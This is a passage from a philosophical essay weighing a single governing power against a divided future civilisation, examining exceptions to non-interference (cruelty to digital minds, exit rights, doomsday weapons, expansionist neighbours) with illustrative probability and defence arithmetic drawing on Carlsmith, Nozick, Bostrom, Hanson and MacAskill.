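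A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, could object that a wasted galaxy is just as great a loss whoever owns it. In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith describes a line of thought that makes this objection more pressing. Two value systems, even those of close friends, might agree on most of today's choices but call for completely different things once their holders could rearrange all the matter in a galaxy.

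But if that were a good enough reason to interfere, almost everyone would have a reason to attack almost everyone else. Carlsmith argues that the more differences people treat as grounds for violence, the more they must accept either violence or uniformity. This is a good argument for keeping the list of exceptions short, though it doesn't settle what should be on it.

### Cruelty inside another group's borders

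Carlsmith would allow intervention against some kinds of cruelty. For example, parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and some abuses inside a country can justify crossing its border. The usual justification is that someone inside the border is already violating someone else's boundaries, which making paperclips does not do. Carlsmith applies the same rule to digital minds.

A utilitarian would treat suffering as enough reason to intervene, and so might also act against a community whose members had freely chosen miserable lives. Someone following Nozick's framework would leave those members alone, because people can give up some of their rights when they join a community. That reasoning would not excuse the religious group's descendants, because a mind created for punishment never agreed to join.

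The exception for cruelty needs careful wording. If "cruelty" covered every serious harm, the religious group could claim that the welfare group was condemning its own members to hell, and invade to save them. Both groups might accept a rule that covered only harms the victims object to.

Enforcing even this narrow rule would take a great deal of monitoring. If a digital mind needed 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, a billionth of the Sun's output could run 19 quadrillion of them, more than two million times the number of people alive today. Inspectors would have to know what almost every large computer was doing. They would also have to distinguish suffering minds from other software, such as weather forecasting programs, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

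The welfare group could avoid an invasion by paying for the victims' release. But if it paid well, others might create victims to sell.

### Members who cannot leave

Nozick's framework would call for intervention on behalf of people who can't leave their community, even if it treats them kindly. A strict religious order is acceptable because its members have chosen it, but people who can't leave have little choice about staying.

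Permission to leave a community isn't enough, because people also need to know about other places, have transport and find a community that will take them in. Jonathan Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, objects that the minimal state would be more of a nightmare than a dream for the old, the sick and the poor. The right to leave is similarly worth little to people whom no other community will accept.

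Deciding where non-interference should stop is harder when children are involved. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should have considered what the children wanted, because missing school might shut them out of the world beyond their community.

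A community that designs its members could make people who never want to leave. Allowing them to leave would then achieve nothing. Someone who values self-government might forbid designing people this way, but parents also try to shape what their children want, and it is unclear where a ban should start.

Monitoring would be easier here than for cruelty, because inspectors could interview members in private. If one member in 1,000 wanted to leave but couldn't, interviews with 3,000 members chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would show that the community was holding people, but it wouldn't free those the inspectors hadn't interviewed. To free them, outsiders would need a right to send ships and offer everyone passage. The religious group might reasonably fear that the same ships would carry spies or weapons.

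### Weapons that endanger everyone

Almost any theory that allows self-defence would allow a group to stop a neighbour from building a weapon that could destroy the whole region. This holds however much respect the neighbour's private choices deserve, because the weapon endangers people outside its borders.

The ban is difficult because it has to work everywhere. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a one-in-a-billion chance every year of setting off such a weapon. The chance that all of them survive a million years is only 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, they would have to cut each group's annual risk to one in 100 billion. One additional, exempt group with an annual risk of one in a million would be as dangerous as the other 1,000 combined were before that cut.

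Inspectors would therefore have to monitor every group without a lapse. They would also have to find the weapon before anyone used it, since vacuum decay, if anyone can cause it, would leave nobody to punish the culprit. If the weapon needed a huge and unusual machine, inspectors could look only for that machine. But if a small laboratory could build the weapon, inspectors would have to watch nearly all research, and would learn how to build it themselves.

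### A neighbour preparing to expand

On Carlsmith's view, a group that grows richer or settles empty stars is only competing, whereas a group that invades its neighbours is an aggressor. A group that builds warships could be preparing to invade or to defend itself. Nozick's framework would protect peaceful communities from imperialists, but this doesn't settle how early the protection may begin.

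People who most fear expansion-only groups would act very early. They might ban the creation of such groups, or limit how fast any group could grow, settle new star systems and arm itself. They argue that expansion-only groups can't be bargained with and may be impossible to stop once they are strong. But such rules restrict people for what they might do later, even though most of them would never have done it.

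False alarms would be common. Suppose one group in 100 is planning an attack, and inspectors correctly identify 90 per cent of the planners but also wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the innocent. About 85 per cent of the accused would then be innocent. Invading after every accusation would start far more wars than it prevented. Closer inspection and a defensive alliance would be better first responses, because they do much less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

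The inspectors would also have to judge intentions, because a probe built to settle an empty star system may look much like one built to seize an occupied system.

### Who would enforce the exceptions?

Someone has to enforce each exception, and an enforcer that can overpower any group that breaks the rules can also overpower groups that keep them. The defence arithmetic shows how strong it would need to be. Suppose the three groups have equal incomes and pay a fixed share to an enforcer, and the enforcer must spend *k* times as much as a defender to win. To defeat any one group that puts all its remaining income into defence, the enforcer needs a share of

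*k* / (3 + *k*).

This is 29 per cent of everyone's income if *k* is 1.2, 40 per cent if *k* is 2 and 77 per cent if *k* is 10. The three groups could still hold out together, but unless they reliably came to one another's aid, the enforcer could conquer them one at a time and would effectively be a singleton.

Strong defences therefore protect cruel groups as well as kind ones. If *k* is 10, the welfare group can live safely next to the expanders, but nobody has the resources to rescue the minds that the religious group is punishing.

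People who want an enforcer tend to imagine the one they would like best, but the one they get might be incompetent or tyrannical, or might use its powers to protect itself from newcomers, as guilds and monopolies have done. However, if a promise of non-interference has no exceptions and no enforcer, it protects societies that punish heretics and lets expansionist groups arm undisturbed until they are ready to attack.

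The dilemma is milder for some exceptions than for others. Helping people who want to leave takes ships and a refuge, and it needs force only if their community refuses to let them go. A ban on weapons that could destroy everyone needs very wide surveillance, but almost every group wants the ban to succeed. Stopping cruelty is harder, because it may mean defeating an unwilling government on its own territory. The best time to prohibit cruelty is therefore before the groups have separate territories, when they can still make the prohibition a condition of settlement.

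### One winner or many owners?

Suppose good values could have either a probability *q* of winning an entire region in a contest or a guaranteed share *q* if the region is divided. If value is proportional to resources, and the rest of the divided region is worth nothing, both options have an expected value of *q*.

The result changes if value isn't proportional to resources, or if some groups do active harm. Suppose good values get 30 per cent, harmless values 60 per cent and cruel values 10 per cent, either as chances of winning or as shares of resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. The table uses a weight of five. "Diminishing" means that value or harm grows with the square root of the share.

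| How good and harm grow with resources | One winner | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Good in proportion, harm ignored | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both in proportion | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Good diminishing, harm in proportion | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Good in proportion, harm diminishing | −0.20 | −1.28 |

Cruelty makes both options worse, but it favours neither as long as good and harm both grow in proportion to resources. Division is better if good has diminishing returns, and a single winner is better if harm does. For example, someone who thinks one region of torture is almost as bad as a whole galaxy of it would prefer a single winner, because that gives a 90 per cent chance of no torture.

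Threats make division less attractive, because they require rivals and a single winner has none. Suppose groups with good values hold 30 per cent of a divided region, and nobody else does harm except by carrying out threats. If harm again counts five times as much as good, using 1 per cent of the region to carry out threats would lower the total from 0.30 to 0.25, and using 6 per cent would cancel the good entirely. Groups that divide the region could avoid this loss by preventing threats, though they might need an enforcer.

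A group's chance of winning may also differ from the share it could get from a division. If ruthless groups fight better, people with good values might have a 20 per cent chance of winning the region but be able to bargain for 30 per cent of it. This favours division, as does Forethought's point that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral view.

### Correcting mistakes

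Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A bad singleton lacks the checks that, according to Bostrom, limit the damage when one state among many fails. People can emigrate from a failing state, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. Successful neighbours give its reformers an example to copy, and other states may overtake or invade it.

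To see how much these corrections might matter, suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of going bad. If it rules the whole region, there is a 20 per cent chance that the whole region goes bad. If three governments divide the region and each independently has the same risk, an average of 20 per cent of the region still goes bad, but the chance that all of it does is only 0.8 per cent. If a bad government also has an even chance of reforming whenever at least one neighbour is good, the average share that stays bad falls to about 10 per cent.

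This advantage disappears if bad governments corrupt or conquer good neighbours as often as good neighbours reform them. It also disappears if borders are completely closed, because people can't emigrate or learn from their neighbours' example. A promise that forbids all contact would therefore lose much of the benefit of living apart.

### The case for unity and the case for division

Bostrom argues for a singleton partly because separate powers may be unable to stop arms races, colonisation races and harmful selection. He adds that a singleton created in advance might divide resources more fairly than a state that had gained a decisive technological lead.

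Treaties could solve some of these problems, so Bostrom's case is strongest against expanders that won't sign one. But using force to create a power strong enough to stop them could cause the war that power is supposed to prevent, and Bostrom acknowledges that this route has serious risks.

Hanson makes a strong case against central power in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but guesses that this would happen much faster under an authority that could regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such an authority because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. If they are wrong, the authority would keep their mistaken values in place and suppress the rivals who might have exposed the mistake.

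Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it, so that each could learn from the others. This is a fair answer to the worry about stagnation but a weak one to the worry about abuse, because a bad singleton would have no reason to keep societies that might challenge it.

MacAskill also replies, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that without any limits on competition, the ideologies that produced the strongest armies would suppress all the others. A divided world might therefore not stay divided. This argument is stronger the easier conquest is. If each group can defend itself with a tenth of its income, Hanson's variety can last without a central power. If attacking takes only slightly more resources than defending, that variety may need a central power to protect it.

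In *Better Futures*, MacAskill prefers to keep the choice open. He uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society could guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views and careful collective decisions. While groups remain close together, division seems to keep the choice open better than a singleton does, because separate groups can still unite later, while a singleton's subjects may never be able to separate. Once the groups have left for distant stars, they may no longer be able to unite.
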